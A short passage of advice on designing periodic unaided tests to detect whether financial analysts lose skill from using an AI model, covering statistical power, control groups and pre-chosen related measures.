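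Repeating the unaided part every six months shows whether the analysts are getting worse, but it will miss small changes. According to Gan and Gan, a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases measures d′ with a standard error of about 0.25. For a single analyst, a fall in d′ between two such tests is significant only if it is about 0.7 or more, for instance from finding 50% of the errors to finding 24%. The average of all twelve analysts is more precise, so if they all change by a similar amount, a fall from 50% to about 42% would be significant.

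Without a control group, the firm still won't know whether AI caused the fall. Reports the analysts wrote before the firm adopted the model can show whether their work was already getting worse, and a firm that doesn't use AI might agree to have its analysts take the same tests.

It also helps to choose several related measures in advance. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that in the Polish colonoscopy study, adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths didn't fall significantly. That is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. Similarly, if the analysts miss more planted errors but can still explain as well as before why a company's profits and cash flow disagree, the firm should look for another cause before it pays for monthly reports without AI.
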